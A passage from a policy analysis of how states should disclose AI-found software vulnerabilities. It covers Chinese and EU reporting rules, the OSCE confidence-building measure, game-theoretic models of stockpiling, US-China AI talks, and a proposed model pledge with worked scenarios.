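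The recipients also differ, though less sharply than critics of China sometimes suggest. CNCERT/CC has a documented link to the Ministry of State Security, and ENISA has no known equivalent. But some European response teams have close ties to their national intelligence services, and Europe's advantage depends partly on institutional habits that a future government could change. Neither law gives foreign vendors an enforceable promise about whether the state will use reported vulnerabilities for intelligence.

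### What "disclose" has to mean

If states pledged only to "report" AI-found flaws, a government could comply by having its agencies send every one to a ministry. China could fairly say that its law already requires more reporting than any Western country's. The volunteers who maintain the affected code might still hear nothing, and more officials would know how to break into the devices that use it. The pledge therefore has to name the vendor as the recipient and require enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the flaw and write a patch.

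A commitment to disclose also has to deal with timing. When a state's own AI system finds a flaw, one agency inevitably knows before the vendor. That agency could promise to write to the vendor within a few days of confirming the flaw, before it gives the details to any other part of government. When a company or researcher reports a flaw to the state, the office that receives the report should check at once that the vendor has the report too.

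Governments that promise to tell the vendor first also need to promise that, once a flaw is reported, no agency will exploit it until users have had a fair chance to patch. Under the Chinese rules, a vendor may learn of a flaw two days before the ministry does. If the repair takes the usual two weeks, an intelligence agency that saw the report would still have twelve days to use the flaw.

Defenders would still need some information early. A response team can warn hospitals that a scanner is under attack and should be disconnected from the network, without describing the flaw in its code. The EU's early warning comes close to this model, and a pledge could allow such warnings for any flaw under attack. Full technical details could go to a defensive team helping with the repair, as long as the ban on exploitation covers everyone the team shares them with.

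That last condition would be awkward for several governments. China would have to remove the Ministry of State Security's office from CNCERT/CC's distribution list, or accept that a report to CNCERT/CC counts as a report to an intelligence agency. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its separation from the people who attack networks depends on internal rules. A pledge could require every state to keep outsiders' reports out of its equities process, as Britain does, and forbid anyone to use a reported flaw while the vendor is repairing it.

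## The OSCE measure and disclosure as confidence building between rivals

A promise not to exploit reported flaws does little to reassure a rival that has no reason to believe it. In March 2016, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted an agreement on reporting flaws specifically to build trust between states. It is the last of the OSCE's 16 confidence-building measures on digital security. The organization's 57 participating states include Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China.

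### What measure 16 contains

OSCE (2016) closely follows norm 13(j). States will, "on a voluntary basis, encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities" and share information on remedies. The measure therefore has the same gaps as the norm on deadlines, recipients and vulnerabilities that states retain.

The UN experts wanted to limit threats to technology, while the OSCE states wanted to increase cooperation and transparency among themselves. The OSCE states also agreed that those exchanging information about flaws should use protected channels, including the national contact points they name under measure 8, so an official in Moscow could in principle warn a counterpart in Washington about a flaw the same day.

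The United States and Russia both helped write the measures. The American representative chaired the drafting group, according to the OSCE. The Russian Foreign Ministry described Russia's contribution as "active" and stressed that the measures were voluntary. They are not binding, but all 57 OSCE states made a political commitment to follow them, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*.

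States' work under measure 16 has mostly been training. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) lists the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania as having volunteered to promote the measure. The OSCE says its online course on coordinated disclosure had about 260 learners by October 2023. At a workshop in Istanbul that September, 34 people from Eastern Europe, the Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia took part in an exercise led by the Dutch national cyber security centre. A workshop for Moldova and Ukraine in October 2025 also covered the measure, according to the OSCE's *Experts and policymakers from Moldova and Ukraine strengthen co-operation in cyber/ICT security*. Pleil judges that states have put measure 16 into practice, but not widely, and that only a few have national disclosure policies. No published account appears to describe one state telling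 another about a flaw under the measure.

By 2022, 98 percent of OSCE participating states had applied at least one of the 16 measures. This is the OSCE's best-known figure, but it may reflect little more than the naming of a contact point, which 56 of the 57 states, also 98 percent, have done.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 badly damaged trust within the OSCE, but work on digital security continued. Pleil notes that Germany began sharing more information about major incidents through the contact network that May because of the tension. The network still meets, partly with American funding. According to the OSCE, its sixth annual meeting, in June 2026, drew 63 representatives from 41 states, compared with 86 from 51 states at the fourth. The published figures don't show whether Russia attended either meeting.

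### Why a costly act builds more confidence

Confidence-building measures date from the Cold War. Pleil's examples include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which first formally set out the aims of such measures. Typically, states share information, give notice of troop movements and let the other side observe exercises. These measures can help prevent a war that neither side intends, though they cannot stop a government that wants one. If a state announces an exercise weeks ahead and invites observers, its neighbour is less likely to mistake it for an invasion.

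Similar mistakes are easy to make in digital security. An engineer who finds a foreign intruder in a power station's controls may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. A state that reports a flaw before using it removes one way of causing such an alarm.

Naming a contact point is useful in a crisis, but a government gives up almost nothing by doing it, so a hostile one would do it as readily as a friendly one. To learn about a rival's intentions, a state needs to see it do something that a hostile government would be less likely to do. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a rival mainly wants to make shared software safer, and a 70 percent chance that it wants to exploit whatever it can. If either kind of government would report a minor flaw, such a report should leave the estimate at 30 percent. Now suppose a safety-minded government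 would report a serious flaw 80 percent of the time and an exploitative one 20 percent. One such report should raise the estimate to 63 percent, a second to 87 percent and a third to 96 percent.

Repetition therefore matters as much as what the discloser gives up with each report. But each report counts as separate evidence in this calculation, and a patient adversary might make all three to win trust that it meant to abuse later. Confidence should grow more slowly than these figures do.

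### Flaws publicly credited to the NSA and GCHQ

Benincasa observes that states may disclose flaws partly to signal responsible behaviour. The signal works only if other governments know who reported the flaw, but intelligence agencies usually report without public credit. For fiscal 2023, the United States published only the total number of flaws it disclosed, which was 39. A few flaws are publicly credited to an agency, mostly in Microsoft's security notices.

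In May 2019 Microsoft credited Britain's NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, with reporting BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Malware could have used it to spread by itself, as WannaCry had done two years earlier, and Microsoft again took the unusual step of patching Windows XP. BlueKeep would have been valuable to almost any intelligence agency, so this is one of the better examples of a government giving up a useful capability by disclosing a flaw.

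The NSA first accepted public credit from Microsoft for reporting a flaw in January 2020. The flaw was in how Windows checks the certificates that show who made a program. The agency had previously reported flaws to the company anonymously. Officials said they hoped to build trust with the security community. They were not referring to trust with Russia or China.

Two later cases are weaker evidence of goodwill. In April 2021 Microsoft credited the NSA with finding four flaws in its Exchange email software, but said its own staff had also found two of them, so the NSA would have lost the use of those two anyway. In October 2022 Microsoft patched a flaw the NSA had reported in the Windows printing service, and in 2024 it revealed that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had been exploiting the flaw since at least June 2020. The NSA's report protected many people, but to Moscow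 it would have looked like a blow to a Russian operation.

A rival also has to ask whether the agency had its own reasons to want the software fixed. American and British ministries run Windows, so even a purely selfish government would report some Windows flaws. It would be more convincing if the NSA reported a serious flaw in a program that is common in Chinese hospitals and rare in American ones. Reporting the video library flaw falls somewhere between, because the agency gives up its access to the foreign ministry but also protects hospitals at home.

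AI complicates this further, because greater overlap between searchers makes disclosure cheaper for an agency and therefore less impressive abroad.

### A game between two states

A simple model helps separate a state's own interest in disclosure from its need for a promise. Suppose two rival states each hold one unpatched flaw that would work against the other, and each must keep it or report it to the vendor. Exploiting the rival is worth 3, and being exploited is worth −5. If both keep their flaws, each gets 3 − 5 = −2. If both report, each gets 0. If only one keeps its flaw, that state gets 3 and the other gets −5.

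When the two flaws are different, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by keeping its flaw whatever the other does. If the rival keeps its flaw, a state gets −2 by keeping its own and −5 by reporting it. If the rival reports, the state gets 3 by keeping and 0 by reporting. Both states therefore keep their flaws and get −2, although each would get 0 if both reported.

Let *q* be the chance that both states hold the same flaw. If they do, a single report to the vendor takes it away from both. A state that reports alone therefore loses 5 only if the flaws differ, so its expected result is −5(1 − *q*). A state that keeps its flaw while its rival reports has an expected result of 3(1 − *q*).

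| What the two states do | A state's expected result | If *q* = 0 | If *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It reports, its rival keeps | −5(1 − *q*) | −5 | −1 |
| It keeps, its rival reports | 3(1 − *q*) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Both keep | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If a rival keeps its flaw, a state does better by reporting its own when −5(1 − *q*) is greater than −2, or when *q* is above 3/5. Above that value, a state should report even if it is certain that its rival will not, so the agencies' complaint that Russia or China would never reciprocate is no longer a good argument against reporting.

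However, if its rival reports, a state still does better by keeping its own flaws, because 3(1 − *q*) is positive unless the flaws are certain to be the same. At *q* = 0.8, each state would prefer that the other report, and might keep its flaws in the hope that the other will. If both keep them, each gets −2, the worst result in that column. A mutual pledge to report would give each of them 0. It would also be easier to honour than a pledge made when the flaws never overlap, since the reward for cheating falls from 3 to 0.6.

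The threshold for *q* is the value of exploiting divided by the loss from being exploited. A highly digitised country that loses 10 from an intrusion should report alone once *q* passes 3/10. A country with few connected systems, which loses only 2 when exploited, gets +1 if both sides keep their flaws. It would prefer that to mutual disclosure, so it has no reason to want a pledge.

In the earlier model of random searching, a state would have to find 1,200 of a program's 2,000 flaws for the overlap *q* to reach 3/5. The studies of human researchers suggest that two particular agencies overlapped much less than this, but the figure for AI is unknown.

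Below the threshold, a pledge depends on the states dealing with each other repeatedly. With *q* at 0, a state that cheats gains 3 per round until its rival finds out. If the rival then goes back to stockpiling the flaws it finds, the cheating state gets −2 per round. Two such rounds cancel the gain from one round of undetected cheating, and eight cancel the gain from five. The NSA used EternalBlue for five years, so slow detection is a realistic worry.

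### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is everyone other than the two states. Criminals may find a flaw that a state keeps secret, and if the expected harm to its own citizens is more than 3, the state is better off reporting the flaw, even when its rival reports everything. Hospitals in neutral countries also run the video library, but their losses don't appear in either state's score. Counting those losses would strengthen the case for disclosure without giving either government a selfish reason to agree.

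The model omits other factors that favour the agencies. It assumes that a report protects everyone at once, but users may take months to install a patch. It also assumes that each side has only one flaw and no other way in. A rival that loses its flaw might find another with AI or use a stolen password, so a report may prevent less harm than the model predicts.

Both governments also need to know *q*, which depends on what is in the other's stockpile. An agency that wants to keep the flaws it has found secret will tend to assume that nobody else has them. The United States and its allies could test this assumption on their own AI systems, though allies using similar American models may find more of the same flaws as each other than they would in a comparison with China.

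### Cheating, secrecy and unequal strength

A state can report a hundred minor flaws and keep its five most serious ones secret. Outsiders can judge how serious the reported flaws are once they are public, so they don't have to rely on the number of reports, and they can also check whether any flaws are missing. Suppose a state announces that it has searched a program and reported everything it found. An independent team searches the same version with a comparable AI system and finds 40 minor flaws and 20 serious ones. If the state had reported 24 of the minor flaws but only two of the serious ones, its rivals could reasonably ask it to explain the difference. Serious flaws may be harder to find, so one such result would not prove cheating, but the same pattern in ten programs would be hard to excuse.

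No test can prove that a stockpile is empty. Pleil warns that an inspection would be intrusive and could expose the flaws. Even a full count of stockpiled flaws would not cover intrusions that rely on tools already on a victim's computers, a method Chinese groups increasingly use. Budgets are a poor substitute for inspection because the same staff and software serve both attack and defence.

Confidence building does not need proof of this kind, and most confidence-building measures have no verification at all. Other governments need only be able to check what a state says it has done. A Cold War observer could confirm that a military exercise matched its announcement without inspecting every barracks in the country.

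A dated cryptographic commitment, like the entries in Anthropic's ledger, is one such check. When an analyst confirms the flaw in the video library, the agency publishes a single hash of the flaw's full description combined with a long random number. The number stops a rival from guessing the description and testing the guess against the hash. The agency then reports the flaw to the four volunteers, who record the date. Once users have had time to install the patch, the agency opens the entry by publishing the description and the number.

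Publishing a hash lets the agency get credit for its report without revealing the flaw too early. If the agency has also promised to open every entry by a fixed date, it can't quietly decide to keep the flaw after publishing the hash. But the hash proves only that the agency had the flaw by that day, not when the agency found it. An agency could exploit a flaw for two years, publish the hash and report the flaw the next day, and it would seem to have reported promptly. The age of the code is better evidence. If the volunteers introduced the mistake in May, an agency that reports it in June can't have exploited it for years. Rivals should give the most weight to quick reports of serious flaws in new code.

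Agencies object that foreign analysts could use public reports to work out which programs an agency examines and how good its AI systems are. A trusted third party could reduce this risk by passing reports to vendors without naming the state that made them, then publishing each country's yearly totals by severity. Rivals would find this less convincing, since they would have to trust the totals instead of seeing the flaws. The third party could partly make up for this by waiting two or three years and then naming the state that reported each flaw.

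Rivals would find it hard to agree on such a body. China is unlikely to trust CERT/CC, which works closely with the US government, and China's rules forbid people to send unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor. A store of unpatched flaws from several countries would also attract thieves. These problems would be easier to manage if the third party received only hashes and dated receipts from vendors, while the details went straight to whoever can fix the software. A response team in a neutral country could do this work with a small staff.

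The hardest objection concerns inequality. States depend on different software, and Russia has ordered foreign products out of its critical infrastructure. They also have unequal access to AI, since Glasswing excluded Chinese and Russian firms. Suppose a state with strong AI finds 1,200 of the 2,000 flaws in a program and its weaker rival finds 200. If both search at random, about 120 flaws will be in both collections, which is 60 percent of the weaker state's collection but only 10 percent of the stronger state's. By reporting everything, the stronger state would deprive its rival of those 120 flaws. If the weaker state reported everything, it would have none left and would still face 1,080 flaws that it did not know about.

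The weaker state therefore gains a great deal if both sides keep a mutual pledge, but takes the larger risk if the other side cheats. The stronger state could reasonably go first. At 60 percent, its own interest already comes close to justifying disclosure in the model, and it can start with software that its rival depends on, where it gives up the most by disclosing and is most likely to change the rival's mind.

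### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

AI's ability to find flaws was a major reason the United States and China resumed talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call the announcement of Mythos on 7 April the turning point. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments planned a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026).

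By September the subject was more specific. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported an American idea that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (TNW, 2026) said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the two countries, had proposed monitoring AI agents in real time. Washington feared that a future Chinese model would match Mythos, and Beijing was privately worried about Mythos.

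The two sides held their first dialogue on AI that month, within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited the White House a few days later, he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of these steps, and neither quoted passage mentions reporting software flaws.

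US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November, before a further meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

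Flaw reporting could fit into these talks if it stays modest. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. One Chinese expert, summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina, would include cyberattacks and critical infrastructure protection, provided the exchange is reciprocal and China does not have to accept rules written by Washington. Bessent oversees both the talks and Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, which his department manages. But treasury and trade officials do not decide which flaws intelligence agencies keep, so a promise about retention would need those agencies' consent.

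MacCarthy and Schonander oppose treating the dialogue as arms control. They prefer parallel steps that each side takes for its own reasons, and cite the 2024 statements by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's. Parallel disclosure would suit a high *q*, because each state would then have its own reasons to report. If *q* is low, parallel statements would leave the agencies as tempted to stockpile as before, and the two governments would need something closer to the bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

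Wider agreement looks further off. TNW reports that the United States asked the G20 in late August not to write AI rules, and that China signed the resulting principles. The OSCE's account of its June meeting mentions rapid technological change but not flaws found by AI. The channel between Washington and Beijing is for serious incidents involving AI models, so it does not cover a flaw that one country's agency finds in the other's hospital software and keeps secret.

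## What a pledge on AI-found flaws would have to say

Years before AI could find flaws in bulk, people were asking governments to report flaws instead of keeping them. The best-known call came from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, at a security conference in San Francisco on 14 February 2017, three months before WannaCry. Smith wanted a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" that, according to Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), would oblige governments to "report vulnerabilities to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them", with no exceptions. He renewed the call two days after WannaCry began, in Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017).

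Microsoft's policy paper on the same convention, *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace*, proposes a weaker commitment. States would agree to a clear policy on acquiring, retaining, securing, using and reporting flaws, with "a strong mandate to report them to vendors". Including retention in the policy implies that states would keep some flaws. The commitment also covers only mass-market products and services, so it would leave out a control system that an engineering firm built for one power station.

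The Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2020), whose members include Microsoft, combined the two versions. It called on each state to have a policy with a strong mandate to report flaws rather than "stockpile, buy, sell, or exploit them". Read literally, the word "buy" would also rule out Geer's plan for the US government to buy up flaws and publish them.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert group that the Dutch government and two research institutes launched in 2017, proposed a norm on equities processes in November 2018. Under the norm, states would create transparent procedures for deciding whether and when to disclose the flaws they know about, with a presumption in favor of disclosure.

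A more recent proposal covers only Europe. Benincasa (2021), in *The Case for Cyber 'Disarmament' in the European Union*, argued that unilateral disclosure of flaws could limit the spread of dangerous cyber weapons better than a treaty modelled on arms control. In 2026 Benincasa added that EU members should converge on basic principles for acquiring, keeping and handling flaws, since the EU has no authority over national intelligence services. Each government could begin by announcing whether it discloses flaws by default, which would help make it normal to expect governments to justify keeping one. The Netherlands did this in 2018, when it acknowledged a process known as "disclose, unless".

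### What governments have tabled

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have put forward an international text on AI-found flaws, or a proposal in the UN talks that states give up stockpiling. The 2026 proposals that mention AI discovery have other aims. Healey and Daniel want to change the American process, and OpenAI's plan is for handling the flaws its own models find.

The UN's Global Mechanism could take up the subject in its thematic group on emerging threats, which Australia and Egypt lead. UNIDIR recorded that France, Japan and Brazil were among the states at the July meeting that described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. But delegates also asked the forum not to duplicate UN work on AI governance, so any state that dislikes an AI-specific text could easily object that it duplicates that work.

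None of the guardrails in Britain's proposed Manchester Compact covers software vulnerabilities. A clause on them could still appear, because the Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking, and the G20 affirmed the principle two months later, as Microsoft recalled. A promise to report flaws would be harder to make because it would also restrict ordinary spying on governments, which the 2015 agreement did not.

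### Three ways to write the promise

Smith's 2017 wording promises full disclosure, which is the easiest design to understand and leaves a state no excuse for breaking it. Smith also wanted an independent organisation, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Such a body might catch a state using a zero-day, but it would have no attack to investigate if the state kept the zero-day without using it. Full disclosure also makes no exception for the rare case where a report would leave users less safe. A government that badly wants to keep even one flaw has to break the promise or refuse to sign, so the states with the largest stockpiles would probably stay out.

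Under a presumption of disclosure, a state reports each flaw unless a review finds a strong enough reason to keep it secret. The Global Commission chose this design, and the United States, Britain and the Netherlands say they already work this way. Those three governments could therefore sign quickly, but a loosely written presumption would not change what they do. The presumption's effect would depend on who reviews the exceptions, how long they last and whether outsiders learn how many there are.

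The weakest design is a duty to run an equities process and describe it in public. The Pall Mall code already calls for its supporters to have an evaluation process, and the steps that Charlet and colleagues proposed in 2017 are a fuller version. A government could meet this duty with very little, such as a panel that has no outside members and never votes to report anything. Public descriptions can also be thin. According to Charlet and colleagues, Canada's signals intelligence agency confirmed in 2017 that it had "a rigorous process" involving a panel of experts from across the agency, but gave few other details. The design would be most useful in countries that have never discussed the question, because a government that writes a charter has to decide which departments should take part.

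The best basis for a pledge is a presumption of disclosure with tightly limited exceptions. It would commit agencies to more than describing their procedures, and governments that spy are more likely to accept it than full disclosure. If different AI systems turn out to find mostly the same flaws, agencies would lose much less by disclosing everything, and states could then remove the exceptions.

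### The trouble with "AI-found"

Any of these designs could apply only to flaws that AI finds. This limit is politically attractive because agencies could keep the stockpiles that their human researchers built up over many years, and governments could present the pledge as a response to a new technology. But the boundary between flaws found by AI and flaws found by people would be very hard to defend.

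People and AI systems usually find a flaw together. An analyst might choose the video library as a target, an AI system might flag 40 suspicious passages of code, an older testing tool might crash the program at one of them, and a second analyst might work out that the crash matters. A pledge could cover flaws that AI "mainly" found, but the agency would decide what "mainly" means. If AI soon assists with every search, the agency could interpret the word to cover all flaws or almost none.

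An agency could also easily relabel AI-found flaws. An analyst can read the code, reproduce the problem by hand and record it as her own discovery. At half a day per flaw, one analyst could relabel 40 flaws in a month, and outsiders could not tell. The agency would do this only for flaws it wanted to keep secret, so a pledge limited to AI-found flaws would fail for the ones that matter most.

States could instead define the scope by software, covering hospital equipment, power stations and widely used open-source libraries. Investigators who caught an agency using a zero-day in a hospital scanner would then have evidence that it had broken the pledge, without knowing how it found the flaw. The list would be hard to agree on, because agencies would press hardest to leave out widely shared code. The video library, for example, runs in both hospitals and foreign ministries, so listing it would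 protect both. If the agencies succeeded, the list would protect the scanner's own software but not the library inside it.

Severity is a third possible boundary. It directs effort to the flaws that could do the most harm, but it depends on judgement. An agency that wants to keep a flaw has a reason to rate it low, and even honest reviewers disagree. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that contractors agreed with 89 percent of the severity ratings Anthropic's Mythos model gave in an early sample of 198 findings. Agreement was much lower in the larger check Anthropic reported in May. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Benincasa argues that a flaw's value in operations depends less on its technical severity than on who knows about it.

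The most workable pledge would cover every flaw the vendor doesn't know about, however it was found, with stricter rules for a list of essential software. It would still use AI to test whether other people could find a flaw. Before keeping a flaw secret, an agency would run a publicly available model on the same code many times, and report the flaw if any run found it. Many runs are needed because a model with a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in one run would find it about 65 percent of the time in ten runs and more than 99 percent of the time in 50.

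Once the flaw is public, outsiders can repeat the test on the old version of the code if the agency used a model that anyone can download. The agency could have written poor instructions on purpose, so their results might differ from its own, and a large difference would be suspicious. The agency would also have to repeat the test as new models appear, because a flaw that no public model finds in January may be easy to find by June.

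### A model pledge

The text below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Words in italics go beyond norm 13(j).

1. States will encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on available remedies.
2. *Each state will report to the vendor every vulnerability that its agencies find, buy or receive and that the vendor does not know about, whether people or AI systems found it.*
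3. *The vendor will receive enough detail to reproduce the vulnerability within seven days of an agency reproducing it or obtaining a working exploit, or later if the vendor asks.*
4. *A board that includes civilian departments may delay a report for six months, and renew the delay once, for an overriding intelligence need. It may not do so for software in the annex, or for a vulnerability that a publicly available AI model can find. The delay ends at once if the state has reason to think that someone else has the vulnerability.*
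5. *The board may also delay a report that would leave users less safe.*
6. *Unless the board has allowed a delay under clause 4, no agency will exploit a vulnerability that the state has found, bought or received, or pass it to anyone who would, until 90 days after a patch is available.*
7. *Every year each state will publish how many vulnerabilities it confirmed, reported and kept, and how long it has kept the oldest.*
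8. *The state will offer a proposed patch, or money to write one, to any vendor that lacks the staff.*

*Annex: medical equipment, controls for power and water supplies, and widely used open-source libraries.*

Only clause 1 restates the norm. Clauses 2 to 8 all concern what the government itself does.

### Finders, recipients and deadlines

Clause 2 covers flaws that an agency finds with a company's model, including during the early access that American developers can offer their government, but it does not bind the company. CEPA points out that when a private company controls such a model, who should decide whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw is contentious. States could use national law to require companies to report flaws, but after the Chinese example many vendors would want to see the wording first.

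The words "buy or receive" would meet the most resistance, because governments have already promised sellers and allies that they will keep some flaws secret. States could limit the clause to agreements they sign after joining the pledge. Members would seldom have to keep flaws secret for each other, since the member that found a flaw would already have had to report it. The clause has to cover flaws an agency receives because a member that wanted to avoid the pledge could otherwise get them from a non-member. The pledge would not cover police who rent a spyware tool without seeing the flaw inside it.

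The state would always report a flaw to the software's vendor. For the video library, the four volunteers would receive the report and could then decide which scanner and phone makers to warn, as maintainers do under the OpenAI plan that Zorz describes. If nobody maintains the software anymore, the state would have to warn its users and suggest ways to limit the danger.

American agencies also have seven days to notify a vendor, but theirs start only after a decision to disclose, which is later than under this pledge. The clock cannot start when an AI system first flags a problem, because even models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has already been fixed, according to researchers cited by Schneier on Security. Under clause 3, an agency could leave thousands of possible flaws unchecked, but it could not use any of them without a working exploit, and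 the clock starts as soon as it has that exploit. Mythos returns a working exploit with its reports, so an agency using a similar system would usually have to report a flaw within a week of discovering it.

A vendor that can't handle a thousand reports at once could ask for them in batches. Clause 6 bars the state's own hackers from using flaws that are waiting to be sent in those batches, flaws that companies report to the government, and flaws whose disclosure would only help attackers. The ban continues for 90 days after a patch is ready. NotPetya struck 105 days after Microsoft's patch, so even this ban would not protect everyone who is slow to install patches.

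### Exceptions, counts and repairs

Agencies would object most to the time limit in clause 4. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted an average of 6.9 years, so with a one-year limit an agency would lose most of an average flaw's useful life. The limit leaves time for an operation with a definite aim, such as reading a foreign ministry's mail before a negotiation, but not for open-ended collection. A government that found this too strict could ask for two years, which would still be firmer than the American process, where a board can renew its decision indefinitely.

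An international pledge should also require the board to consider the safety of users in every country. British officials weigh the ways to mitigate a flaw, its intelligence value, and the risk to Britain and its allies if they keep it secret, according to ITPro. Under those criteria, the danger to a hospital in Kenya might not count. The other members could reasonably refuse to sign a pledge that didn't require the board to consider their users.

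The last sentence of clause 4 deals with theft. If it had applied in 2016, the NSA would have had to report each flaw the Shadow Brokers might plausibly have held, once the group had released its first batch of tools. The agency could still have argued about what counts as a reason to think a flaw had been stolen, but it would have had to make that argument to a board with civilian members.

Clause 7 would add the number of flaws kept, which the American figures leave out. The age of the oldest flaw kept would show whether the time limit was working. If agencies worry that the totals reveal how good their AI is, states could publish a year late or round the numbers. Charlet and colleagues note that many observers also want to know how governments acquire flaws and protect their hacking tools from theft. Counts don't cover either, so inspectors who can see secret files, as Britain's can, would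 have to check.

Help with repairs would cost little compared with military spending. If an engineer needs two days to write and test a proposed patch, 1,000 flaws would take 2,000 working days, or about nine engineers for a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $2.3 million, less than half of RAND's lowest estimate for keeping a single cyber weapon working for a year. Clause 8 also offers money because some volunteers would refuse code from a foreign government.

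### A thousand flaws under each design

Suppose an agency's AI system finds 1,000 flaws in a year. Analysts confirm all of them, the vendors don't know about any of them, and 40 would be useful for intelligence. The results also depend on a few other assumptions.

Under a presumption of disclosure, the agency asks to keep the 40 useful flaws and reports the other 960. A strict board lets it keep 10 of the 40, and a lenient one lets it keep them all. If the agency only has to describe its process, it keeps the 40 and leaves unreported another 360 in products that its own government doesn't use. Under the model pledge, 24 of the 40 are in software listed in the annex, a public AI model finds eight of the other 16, and the board allows a delay for four of the remaining eight.

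The last two columns show how many of the unreported flaws other people would find within a year, assuming they find 20 percent or 50 percent.

| Design | Reported | Not reported | Others find, at 20% | Others find, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure of "AI-found" flaws, with 40 relabelled | 960 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Presumption, strict board | 990 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
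| Presumption, lenient board | 960 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Duty to describe a process | 600 | 400 | 80 | 200 |
| Model pledge | 996 | 4 | About 1 | 2 |

How a pledge defines "AI-found" can matter more than how absolute its promise is. A pledge to disclose every AI-found flaw is stricter on paper than a presumption of disclosure, but an agency that relabels its 40 best finds as not AI-found can keep them, just as it could if a lenient board applied the presumption.

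The share of flaws reported is also a poor test, because an agency that keeps every flaw it wants would still report 96 percent, more than the 91 percent the NSA announced in 2015. The figure requested in clause 7 is therefore the number of flaws kept.

If a pledge only requires the agency to describe its process, most of the flaws it doesn't report are ones it has no use for. They go unreported because checking and sending them takes staff time, and nothing requires the agency to do it. Some governments might report far more than 600, but the pledge would also permit them to report none. A presumption of disclosure would help a lot even with a lenient board, because the agency would have to report 360 more flaws without giving up any intelligence.

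The figures for the model pledge are more sensitive to the assumptions. If the annex left out open-source libraries, only four of the 40 useful flaws might be in listed software instead of 24. If a public model again found half of the rest and the board let the agency keep half of what remained, the agency would keep nine flaws instead of four. The 20 and 50 percent rates are probably too high for these flaws, since public models have already searched for them without finding them.

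Reporting a flaw also doesn't fix it. At the rate seen in Anthropic's open-source programme, vendors would patch about 120 of the 1,000 flaws in the first several months. Those would include about five of the 40 useful flaws if the agency sent its reports in random order, and possibly none if it sent those 40 last. An agency that had promised only to report could then tell vendors about all 1,000 flaws and keep using the 40 useful ones for months, so clause 6 also forbids it to exploit them.
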